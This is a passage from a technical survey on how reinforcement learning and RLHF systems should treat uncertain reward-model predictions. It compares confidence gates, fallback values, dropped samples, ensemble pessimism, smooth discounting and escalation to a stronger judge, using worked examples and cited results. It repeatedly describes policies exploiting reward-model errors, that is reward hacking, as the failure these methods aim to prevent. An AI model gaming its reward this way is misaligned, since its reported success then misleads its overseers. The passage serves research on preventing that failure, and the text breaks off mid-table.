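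The constant can also spoil the disagreement on which the gate depends. If one ensemble member scores two answers 3 and 1 and another scores them 8 and 6, both give the first answer an 88% chance of winning. They agree on everything the comparisons could have taught them. But the standard deviation of their scores for the first answer is 3.5, and a gate on raw scores would probably reject it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that the minimum or median of an ensemble is meaningless for the same reason. Its remedy adds a small penalty to the training loss:

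η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one and η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls both members towards scores of 1 and −1, which removes the false disagreement.

After this correction, zero lies halfway between the scores of the better and the worse response in a typical training pair. As the policy improves, most of its responses score above zero, so a fallback of zero that was neutral at the start of training gradually becomes a penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists another common remedy, subtracting a running mean from the rewards, which keeps zero near the score of a current average response. A single running mean for all prompts doesn't remove the differences between prompts, so the cooking question would keep its advantage over the legal one.

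### Dropping the sample

When training a language model, the designer can leave a response with an uncertain reward out of the update instead of choosing a replacement reward. A common training method samples several responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

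Suppose the reward model scores three of four responses 3, 1 and 1, and the gate rejects its score for the fourth. Filling in 0 makes the average 1.25, so the fourth response gets an advantage of −1.25, the lowest in the group. If the same reward model scored everything 5 points lower, the rejected response would get the highest advantage instead.

| Treatment of the rejected response | Scored 3 | Scored 1 | Scored 1 | Rejected |
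|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in 0 | +1.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Fill in 0, all scores 5 lower | +0.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | +2.50 |
| Drop it, on either scale | +1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | no update |

Dropping the response gives the same result on both scales because the constant cancels within the group. Filling in the average of the three accepted scores, 1.67, would produce the same advantages for the accepted responses and give the rejected one an advantage of zero. This neutral value depends on the prompt and on the other responses.

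The drawback of neutrality is that nothing pushes the policy away from the rejected response. If that response resembles the one that scored 3, the update will probably make both more likely, since the same weights produce them. The policy can drift until the gate rejects whole groups, and then only the KL penalty pulls it back. A group with one accepted response also provides no learning signal, because that response's score equals the average of the accepted scores. If the gate accepted half the responses at random, 5 in 16 groups of four would have at most one accepted response.

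Dropping a rejected prediction works less well in a game. The return is a sum over steps, so leaving out one step's reward is the same as counting it as zero. The designer can instead remove the whole step from the training data of an agent such as a DQN. The agent's estimate for that action then depends on how the network generalizes from other steps, and it often stays close to zero, where it started.

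That is not neutral either. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows this for ordinary agents without a gate. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the values of familiar actions during training, while those of untried actions stay near zero, so untried actions look better to the agent. In a maze with a single reward in the far corner, this made the agent explore more effectively than a standard bonus for rarely visited states did. Adding a constant makes the agent cautious. An ordinary agent eventually tries the untried action and corrects its value, but a gate prevents that correction unless the reward model retrains and its members begin to agree.

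### Two language-model systems

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, used both dropped samples and penalties. Their reward model learns from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, so its scale is less arbitrary than one derived from comparisons. It predicts a mean and a variance for each attribute, and the sum of the variances is its uncertainty. They also built an ensemble of three such models and measured uncertainty as the largest gap between any two members' scores. They used the ensemble to pick the best of n responses and a single model's variance to filter training data.

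Lou and colleagues dropped data in iterative DPO (direct preference optimisation). A language model gives several answers to each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranks them, and the language model trains directly on the resulting pairs of better and worse answers. Lou and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs with the lower uncertainty. Without this filter, their reward model did much worse than the one recommended for this language model, and training could even make the language model worse. With the filter, their reward model beat the recommended one. This is good evidence that discarding data can make a poorly matched reward model useful. As with FRESH, though, there was no control that discarded data at random.

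When training with PPO, long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, Lou and colleagues penalized responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold instead of dropping them. They wanted the policy to stop producing such responses, which dropping them would not achieve. With no threshold, the trained model beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all improved on that, and 50, the most lenient, did best. Lou and colleagues explain that stricter thresholds leave too few responses with acceptable uncertainty to train the model well.

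*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps every reward but subtracts λ times an uncertainty score from it. Its reward model also predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response, but learns them from comparisons. A 3-billion-parameter language model trained this way reached a win rate of 54.7% against GPT-4o's answers, compared with 49.1% when trained with a standard reward model, and it kept improving for 960 steps instead of 640. A λ of 10 worked best, while 0 gave roughly the standard result. At 50, the language model failed to explore and did not settle on a stable strategy, so too heavy a penalty can stop learning, as too strict a filter can.

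Their uncertainty score is odd because it measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, so a response that stands out counts as certain. Suppose the recent responses all have reward distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another response like them has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points at λ = 10. A response with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 has an overlap of about 0.52 and loses only about 5, even though its reward is much less certain. The score therefore favours the kind of response that an optimiser finds when it exploits an error in the reward model. The method still did well in the experiment and beat a version that subtracted the standard deviation, but the win rate alone does not establish that it penalised the right responses.

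### MOReL and the halt state

The most developed argument for treating the unfamiliar as bad comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) applies a confidence threshold to a learned model of the environment's dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The paper assumes the reward is known. The agent practises inside the learned model and may find actions whose predicted consequences are excellent but wrong, which is much the same danger as with a learned reward model.

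Kidambi and colleagues train four networks with different starting weights and different orders of data. Their disagreement is the distance between the two predictions that lie furthest apart:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

One network that differs from the rest can therefore trigger a rejection. To set the threshold, they compute the disagreement for every state-action pair in the dataset and take the mean plus β standard deviations. This bases the threshold on data the networks were trained on and scales it to the units of the states. They tune β between 0 and the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the dataset. At that upper limit, every pair in the dataset passes.

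When the agent crosses the threshold, the practice run stops and the agent receives the lowest reward in the dataset minus 30, 50, 100 or 200 points, depending on the task. In the theoretical version, the agent instead enters a state called HALT and earns −R_max, the worst possible reward, on every step from then on.

The difference matters if ordinary rewards are negative. An agent that expects −1 per step forever has a discounted return of −100 at γ = 0.99, so a single penalty of 50 is the better outcome and the agent will try to trigger the halt. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* warns of the same effect in tasks with several possible endings, where heavy penalties can lead the agent to end the episode without finishing the task. The endless penalty removes this incentive because no other outcome can have a lower return.

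With HALT in place, Kidambi and colleagues prove that the learned model can't flatter a policy by much. Apart from a term for errors about the starting state,

true value ≥ value in the pessimistic model − 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²

where α is the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any state and action that the gate accepts. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100. An α of 0.001 then allows an overestimate of 20 points, and an α of 0.01 allows 198, at which point the guarantee says almost nothing. It also requires a gate that accepts only predictions with an error of at most α. Disagreement among four networks cannot certify that, so the theorem describes an ideal that the practical system approximates.

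Pessimism can also make the model undervalue a good policy, by up to 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the expected value of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches something unfamiliar. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 73 points if T is 100 and 1.3 points if T is 500. The penalty therefore does the most harm when the best policy reaches something unfamiliar early. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can do much better.

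A simpler version of the argument applies to a gated reward model. Suppose accepted predictions overstate the true reward by at most ε and the fallback is never higher than the true reward. Then the predicted value of any policy exceeds its true value by at most ε/(1 − γ). A fallback of zero meets the fallback condition if the true reward cannot be negative. If the true reward ranges from −1 to 1, −1 is the only value in that range that does.

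MOReL had the highest score in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, against 5 for the next best method. On a second benchmark, D4RL, its average score was 64.4 and the runner-up's was 54.9. Comparing agents trained with and without the safeguard is more informative here. Agents trained in the learned model with the safeguard improved steadily. Those trained without it often did as well as the best earlier methods, but in three of the four tasks their performance could collapse after a few hundred updates. This collapse closely resembles overoptimisation of a reward model, and the gate with its penalty largely prevented it. However, Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings by testing policies in the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do.

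Later methods often dropped the confidence threshold. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) describes COMBO, which directly lowers the value of actions unlike those in the data, and RAMBO, which trains the dynamics model to predict outcomes that are unfavourable to the policy. A major advantage of COMBO is that it needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty, which can be inaccurate and hard to obtain.

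### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Penalising unfamiliar behaviour can sometimes produce a good policy even when the reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took standard offline datasets and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained around 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In Hopper, a task where a simulated robot should move forward as fast as possible without falling over, agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the behaviour in the dataset, and occasionally better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

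Li and colleagues explain this by pessimism and the way people collect data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm treats leaving the data as the worst outcome. In effect, it maximises whatever reward it is given while staying within the data. If the reward is zero everywhere, it only tries to stay within the data. They prove this for a range of algorithms, including MOReL.

The condition's effect depends on the data. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so recordings of bad hopping are short, and the only way to stay within the data for long is to hop well. Li and colleagues show this with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. With any of the three wrong rewards, a pessimistic agent finds the key. An agent that only copies the recorded actions fails, because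 an action can be common in the data and still lead to states outside it a few steps later.

The effect disappears when an agent can survive without succeeding. In HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, all recordings last 1,000 steps, so an agent can stay within the data and still run badly. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. Diverse data also weaken the effect, since they offer many ways to survive, including poor ones. More data can then make the agent depend more on a correct reward. The effect also requires a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm. CQL, a popular offline method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the task Walker2d. Li and colleagues warn that even a correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour if the data favour behaviour that the user does not want.

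These findings suggest that part of MOReL's advantage may have come from tasks in which avoiding the unfamiliar is nearly the same as not falling over. MOReL won all five Hopper comparisons in its first benchmark and none of the five in HalfCheetah, and on D4RL its top scores were all in Hopper and Walker2d. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline method with wrong rewards as a control. One could test a gated reward model that falls back on a penalty in the same way, by replacing all accepted predictions with zeros and keeping the penalty. If the agent does just as well, the reward model's predictions have contributed nothing.

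Survival instinct will probably help less when the gate is applied to a reward model. Records of competent behaviour contain mostly actions worth repeating, but a reward model must also be trained on bad examples so that it can recognise them. Every comparison includes a losing response, and most of the labels in FRESH's Bowling experiment were "bad". A familiar input is therefore only one that resembles something a person has judged, whether good or bad. An agent that stays close to such inputs still needs the reward model's scores to tell the good ones from the bad.

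### Choosing a fallback

Some environments, unlike those in the ITERS tasks, supply a sound reward of their own. Adding nothing for a rejected prediction is then reasonable if the learned reward is a bonus that is never negative or the designer has centred it. An uncentred learned reward that can take either sign would reintroduce the arbitrary constant, even if it were added to a perfect game score.

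For a language model with no other reward, dropping rejected responses is the safest default when there are several responses to each prompt, because it doesn't depend on which reward value counts as zero. It should be combined with a KL penalty to limit drift. If the policy keeps producing responses that the gate rejects, dropping them won't stop it, so they should be penalized instead. Each rejected response should then get a reward below the average of the accepted responses to the same prompt, rather than below a fixed number.

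In a task with many steps and no other reward, no way of skipping a step is neutral. Treating the unfamiliar as bad makes sense if the familiar options include an acceptable one and stopping is safe. MOReL halts only inside its learned model, where stopping does no harm. Stopping is usually safe for a real robot arm too, but not for a car in the fast lane. A flat penalty also doesn't help the agent recover once it is in trouble, because every unfamiliar action leads to the same halt and training gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that leads back to familiar states.

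## The case for discounting instead of cutting off

A gate turns disagreement into a yes-or-no decision, whatever the fallback. With a threshold of 1, it accepts a prediction in full at a standard deviation of 0.99 and discards it at 1.01, although the two predictions are about equally reliable. Discounting instead lowers the reward smoothly as disagreement grows, so a slight change in disagreement only slightly changes the agent's reward.

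A gate also discards whatever the ensemble members agree on. Suppose ten reward models score a response, with eight giving it 2 and two giving it −4. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so a gate with a threshold of 1 rejects the prediction and gives the agent a fallback reward, here zero. If eight models give −4 and two give 2, the mean drops to −2.8, but the standard deviation is still 2.4, so the agent receives the same reward as it did for the response that most of the models rated well.

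Some indirect evidence suggests that uncertain rewards are worth keeping. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) studies reward functions built from several components. Removing the components with high uncertainty lowered performance by 19%, 83% and 51% in three comparisons, and agents took longer to discover important states early in training. A gate could lower performance much less, because it ignores a prediction only on certain inputs, while these comparisons removed components on every input.

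### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the K scores of an ensemble into one reward:

mean: r̂ = (1/K) Σ rₖ

worst-case optimisation: min rₖ

uncertainty-weighted optimisation: r̂ − λ · (1/K) Σ (rₖ − r̂)²

The mean ignores disagreement among the members. If one of five members overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2 and the policy can exploit that. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. However, a single member that scores too low can decide the reward. The last rule subtracts the variance, multiplied by λ, from the mean. Because variance is in squared units, the right λ depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the designer has to halve λ to keep the same balance.

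Taking the worst case separately for each response can be too pessimistic. Suppose two equally plausible reward models score two responses. Model A gives them 3 and 0, while model B gives them 0 and 3. The minimum is 0 for both responses, but a policy that gives each one half the time earns 1.5 on average whichever model is right. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) instead take the worst case over whole reward functions, so that a single pessimistic function scores every response. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response by its own uncertainty. Their objective also subtracts the reward of some reference responses, which cancels any constant added to all scores. To avoid keeping several large reward models in memory, they estimate uncertainty from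 a single model by measuring how far a response lies from the training data in the last layer's representation.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. The method trains several policies, calculates the reward each one implies and uses the lowest. These rewards can differ by arbitrary constants, which could change which one is lowest, so the method first subtracts each policy's average implied reward on responses to the same prompt that the policy was not trained on.

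### The 2023 experiment

Coste and colleagues tested their three rules in the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models differing only in random seed. Most of the results come from reward models with 44 million parameters. The experiments used both clean labels and labels with 25% noise.

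The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average result for single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the minimum or the variance penalty led to no overoptimisation with either type of label, while using the mean led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. All three rules achieved similar gains with clean labels, so much of the benefit there came from having five models rather than from penalising their disagreement.

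Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but did not end it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which caused no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's performance. The ensemble still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

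These results support using an ensemble pessimistically, but they don't show that the pessimism has to be smooth, because none of the rules used a hard cutoff.

### One formula behind the three rules

For several years, designers chose between these three seemingly unrelated rules by experiment. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), derives all three from one formula.

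Imagine an opponent who wants a response to look bad. The opponent may give some ensemble members more weight than others, but has to pay for departing from equal weights. If wₖ is the weight on member k, the effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

r̃ = min over w of { Σ wₖ rₖ + b · Σ wₖ log(K wₖ) }

The first sum is the reweighted average score. The second is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights, and b is its price. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights adding up to one, gives weights proportional to exp(−rₖ/b), so the members with the lowest scores count most. When we insert these weights into the expression, the individual scores cancel, leaving

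r̃ = −b log[(1/K) Σ exp(−rₖ/b)] = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

For the ensemble with eight scores of 2 and two of −4, the opponent puts 99% of the weight on the two low scores when the penalty coefficient b is 1. The reweighted average is −3.94, and adding the penalty of 1.54 gives a total of −2.40.

If b is very large, the opponent cannot afford to change the weights, and the effective reward is the mean. As b approaches zero, changing them becomes free, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the effective reward is the minimum. For large but finite b, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

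r̃ ≈ mean − variance/(2b)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b). It is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution and an approximation otherwise. The table applies the rules to the original ensemble and to its mirror image, which has the same mean and variance but two unusually high scores instead of two low ones.

| Rule | Eight at 2, two at −4 | Eight at −0.4, two at 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
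| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gate with threshold 1, fallback 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, b = 1 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| Exact formula, b = 1 | −2.40 | −0.18 |
| Variance penalty, b = 0.25 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Exact formula, b = 0.25 | −3.6 | −0.34 |
| Minimum | −4 | −0.4 |

At b = 0.25, the variance penalty gives −10.7, although no ensemble member scores the original response below −4. No reweighting of the members can justify such a number. The penalty drops below the lowest score whenever b is less than 0.6. (These figures divide the squared deviations by K, as Coste and colleagues do. Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1, which gives −2.40 and −12.0.)

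In the reverse case, the policy has found a response that misleads two of the ten models, which an ensemble should catch. The exact formula returns a value close to the majority's score. The variance penalty is the same for both ensembles, because squaring the deviations removes their sign, and even at b = 1 it lowers this response's reward far below any member's score.

Adding further terms to the approximation does not reliably fix it. For the original ensemble at b = 10, the next term improves the result from 0.512 to 0.477, against an exact value of 0.478. At b = 1, it moves the result from −2.08 to −5.5, further from the exact value and again below the minimum. Hahami and colleagues suggest corrections for skewed scores when the ensemble is large enough to estimate them. For small ensembles, they recommend the plain variance penalty, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate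 the higher terms. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

Hahami and colleagues set b equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which appears to remove the need to tune λ. They describe this as a simplification, since the KL coefficient limits how far the policy moves, while b limits how far the opponent can distort the ensemble. A KL coefficient of 0.01, as in the PPO experiments of 2023, would imply λ = 50. In the best-of-n experiments, which have no KL coefficient, a λ of 0.5 worked best. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated uncertainty estimates.

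The designer chooses to lower the reward under uncertainty because of the danger of overoptimisation, and the formula only determines how it is lowered. The mathematics does not require this choice. A closely related derivation, which treats the scores as possible true rewards and averages over them, gives +b log E[exp(r/b)]. This value is never below the mean, and it is 1.78 for the original ensemble at b = 1. The paper is purely theoretical, so whether the exact formula trains better policies than the older rules is still an open question.

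### When most of the judges are wrong

Pessimism can also remove the signal that the agent needs. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which eight simulated judges graded answers to mathematics problems from Gemma 2B, a small language model. Each judge awarded 1 point for an answer that matched its target and 0 otherwise. Six, three or one of the judges had the correct target, depending on the version of the test, and the language model had no information about which ones.

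If six of the eight judges are correct, the right answer receives six ones and two zeros. The minimum is then 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so the language model learns nothing from it. The mean minus one standard deviation is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32, so the right answer still scores higher. If only three judges are correct, the right answer scores 0.375 − 0.48 = −0.11, which is lower than the 0 given to an answer that every judge rejects. The penalty produces a negative score whenever some but fewer than half of the judges accept an answer.

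The paper's method, ROSA, keeps all eight rewards separate. It draws several answers, takes the highest score each judge gives to any of them, and averages those scores. The language model then learns to spread its answers over the judges' targets instead of avoiding all disputed answers. Across the three noise levels, ROSA coped better with the wrong judges than ordinary training or either pessimistic rule. It also did better on unseen competition problems, but a problem there counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, which favours varied answers. These judges had incompatible targets, whereas reward models trained on the same comparisons usually agree on most responses.

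*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that no single way of combining scores suits every pattern of errors. Combining scores also can't reveal an error that all of them share.

### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

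J = μ / [1 + λ(α σₘ + β σₕ)]

Here μ is the mean of five estimates of an action's future reward, σₘ is their standard deviation, and σₕ is the standard deviation of three annotators' ratings. With the main experiments' settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), a combined disagreement of 1 divides the score by 2, and a combined disagreement of 3 divides it by 4.

Division never turns a positive score negative, so it avoids results like −10.7. But it moves negative scores towards zero as well. An action's score of −4 rises to −2 when the disagreement is 1, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Singha's proof that the score falls as uncertainty rises covers only positive values.

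In the simplest test, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid. The goal is worth 10 points, each step costs 0.1, and a trap gives 4 points although the true objective penalises it. After 500 episodes, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode and the discounting agent almost never did. Singha also tested parts of the system separately:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.2 |
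| Measures both kinds of disagreement, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for the annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for the estimates' disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty made little difference until the agent acted on it. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, the full method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%.

This test is much easier than a real one because its simulated annotators disagree more at the traps by design. The noisiest has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere. Real annotators may well all be misled by the same result, so disagreement would not reveal the trap.

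The agent also probably did not learn the task. On the small grid, its average true return was −4.0, which is what it would get by using all 40 permitted steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal. The results are inconsistent here as well. The reported observed return is 9.1 and the reported gap between observed and true return is 3.2, but 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the discounting agent stayed near a return of 110 while ordinary agents reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher returns to flaws in the simulator that the agents exploited, but the discount could also have produced this difference by slowing learning.

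### Discounting the update

Two other methods leave the predicted reward alone and use uncertainty to limit how much the policy changes. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward:

r̂ − σ² log(π/π₀)

where π is the response's current probability and π₀ its probability at the start. Making a response 2.7 times as likely costs 1 point if the variance is 1 and 4 points if it is 4. An uncertain response therefore tends to stay near its original probability. This is an attractive answer to the question of what to use as a fallback, because the starting policy takes the place of an arbitrary reward of zero.

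Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, using the mean and variance of ten reward models. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO, then evaluated them with a larger reward model. The average results were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.34 and 0.31, but their method's results varied much less. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% with PPO to 5% with their method.

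They also tested six combinations of two newer language models with prompted judges. Each judge gave an interval for the score, training used a random number from that interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The risk fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in one of the weakest. But because the true reward was defined as the midpoint of the judge's own interval, these tests don't cover cases where the judge is wrong.

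Some of the improvement may have come from a stronger KL penalty overall. With scores between 1 and 100, an interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the KL penalty 33 times as strong as usual. This would keep the policy closer to its starting point even if the variances were uninformative. Ordinary PPO with a uniformly higher KL penalty would be a useful control. However, there is some evidence that the differences between variances matter. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the range of scores, which made the variances more alike, the advantage over ordinary PPO shrank.

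Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead shrink the advantage of each uncertain response. Their reward model predicts a range for the score, and they convert the width of that range into a noise variance. The weight on the response is

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the signal variance is their estimate of how much the true rewards differ within the group. The weight is one half when the two are equal and approaches zero as the noise grows.

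They tested only how well the reward model predicted ratings and left broader tests of policy training to future work. On each of three datasets, they kept the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty. These predictions explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best competing methods. Keeping one half and discarding the other is a gate with 50% coverage, so the results support a threshold at least as much as they support smooth weighting.

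### What a gate can do that a discount cannot

If a prediction is meaningless, the agent still receives part of it after a discount. In Singha's grid, the annotators' disagreement rose to about 1.25 near the trap. If the five value estimates agreed, an action valued at 4 would still score 1.8 after the discount, which is attractive when the penalty for each step is only 0.1.

The problem is more serious when the prediction grows with distance from the training data. In the earlier example of five straight lines, the mean prediction is 0.8x, the true reward never exceeds 1, and x = 10 is the furthest point the agent can reach. The lowest line is 0.7x, so under worst-case optimisation the agent goes to x = 10 expecting a reward of 7. The exact formula always lies between the lowest line and the mean and keeps rising with x, so the agent goes to x = 10 whatever the value of b. Division also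 fails, because the prediction and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to x, so the score rises towards a constant and never falls.

The variance penalty can stop the agent because variance grows with x². But at λ = 0.5, the penalized reward at x = 10 is still about 7.7. λ would have to be more than 50 for the penalized reward to peak near x = 1.25, where the true reward levels off. The gate with a threshold of 0.1 stopped the agent at about x = 1.26. A discount keeps the agent near the data only if the penalty eventually grows faster than the predicted reward. A gate needs only enough disagreement to cross its threshold, provided its fallback is no better than the rewards available in familiar states.

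Removing a prediction can also keep it from distorting the advantages of the other responses in its group. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses in which a good, concise one scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. The group average is 9, so the good response has an advantage of −1. Their method can reduce the weight of the padded response almost to zero, but it still compares the others with the unweighted average, so the good response's advantage stays negative. A gate that dropped the padded response would lower the average to 5.3 and give the good response an advantage of +2.7. A smooth method could achieve much the same effect by also weighting the average.

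Discounting doesn't remove the need for tuning either. Singha found that exploitation returned when λ was below 2, while the agent became too cautious above 10. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used an automatic search to choose the uncertainty penalty together with related settings, such as the number of models. The best settings were very different from those researchers had chosen by hand and performed much better. Taking the minimum across the ensemble has no coefficient to tune, but the result depends on the ensemble's size, because adding a member can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

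### No direct comparison yet

No published experiment appears to have compared a gate with a smooth discount on the same reward model. The closest comparison is between two offline reinforcement learning methods. MOPO (2020) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward at every step, while MOReL halts the agent when uncertainty passes a threshold. Li and colleagues treat them as two versions of the same idea. Both did much better than the same kind of training without a safeguard, but they differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which form of penalty is better. Lu and colleagues tested MOReL's disagreement measure alongside several others, but used all of them as smooth penalties.

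*SPAR* (2026) compares hard and soft filtering directly, though it filters recorded actions by their estimated advantage and not by a reward model's uncertainty. The better choice depended on the task. Soft filtering was far better in a large maze with a sparse reward. The agent has to combine pieces of different recordings to find a route through the maze, and the steps that connect them often look unremarkable on their own. A hard filter can remove these steps when their estimated advantage fluctuates around zero. A gate on a learned reward could do similar damage if the uncertain states lie between the familiar ones and the goal.

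A fair test would use the same ensemble, fallback and KL penalty for both rules and allow as many training runs for tuning the threshold as for tuning the coefficient. It should also include a combined rule that discounts predictions whose uncertainty is below a threshold and rejects the rest. This rule would keep the information in mild disagreement and still prevent the agent from following a straight line to x = 10, but it would add a second setting to tune.

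## The case for asking or exploring where the model is uncertain

A gate can stop a reward model from learning. An agent that gets no reward in unfamiliar states learns to avoid them. If people label only what the agent does, as they do in FRESH, nobody labels those states, so they stay unfamiliar and the gate keeps rejecting the predictions for them.

Suppose a familiar route earns 1 point and an unfamiliar one is really worth 5. The gate rejects the prediction for the unfamiliar route, so the agent receives 0 there and takes it only by accident. If the route requires three particular choices in a row, and random exploration makes each 2.5% of the time, the agent completes it about once in 64,000 episodes. An operator who watches 1,000 episodes has less than a 2% chance of seeing that happen.

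The loop is easier to break with a language model, because the response already exists when the reward model scores it, so the designer can withhold the reward and still have someone judge the response. The loop forms only if training makes responses that the reward model is uncertain about rare. In either case, the objection is a reason to treat low confidence as a cue to gather information, by consulting a better judge or having the agent explore.

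### Calling a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores comparisons with a fast reward model and sends only the uncertain ones to a slower judge, DeepSeek-R1. This language model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes it too slow to score every comparison during training.

The reward model takes a prompt and two responses together and predicts the difference in reward between the responses. It learned from 6,766 human comparisons, each presented in both orders. Predicting a difference avoids the arbitrary constant in ordinary reward models' scores, which can make those models appear to disagree.

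Xu and colleagues get their uncertainty estimate from one network instead of an ensemble, using a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process). Spectral normalization limits how far a layer can stretch its input, which helps distances inside the network reflect how unlike two inputs are. The last layer converts the network's internal representation into a list of features φ, each of them a cosine, and a weighted sum of these gives a raw prediction g. After training, one more pass through the data yields a matrix V and an uncertainty u:

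V⁻¹ = τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ  and  u = √(1 + λφᵀVφ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for training pair i, I is the identity matrix, and τ and λ are constants. Each training pair shrinks V in the direction of its own features, so u is large for inputs whose features the data barely cover. For example, with a single feature equal to 1, τ = λ = 1 and every pᵢ at 50%, u falls from 1.41 with no data to 1.22 after 4 pairs and 1.05 after 36. g cannot keep rising with distance as the five straight lines do, because cosines are bounded.

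The model outputs g/u. In Singha's grid, division had the drawback of raising bad scores towards zero. In this model, zero means a tie, so division only moves an uncertain comparison towards 50%.

If the uncertainty u is below a threshold, training uses the prediction g divided by u. If u is above it, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses, and its verdict replaces the prediction with a large positive number for a win, a large negative one for a loss or zero for a tie. Each response's advantage is its average difference from the other responses to the same prompt. The system therefore scales down mildly uncertain predictions and replaces more uncertain ones with a fresh judgement instead of a fixed number. It doesn't send close calls to the judge if the inputs are familiar, because a stronger judge may not help where people disagree.

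Xu and colleagues compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. The table gives accuracy and running time on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons that test whether a reward model detects small changes in content despite differences in style.

| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random sent | Time, most uncertain sent | Time, random sent |
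|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
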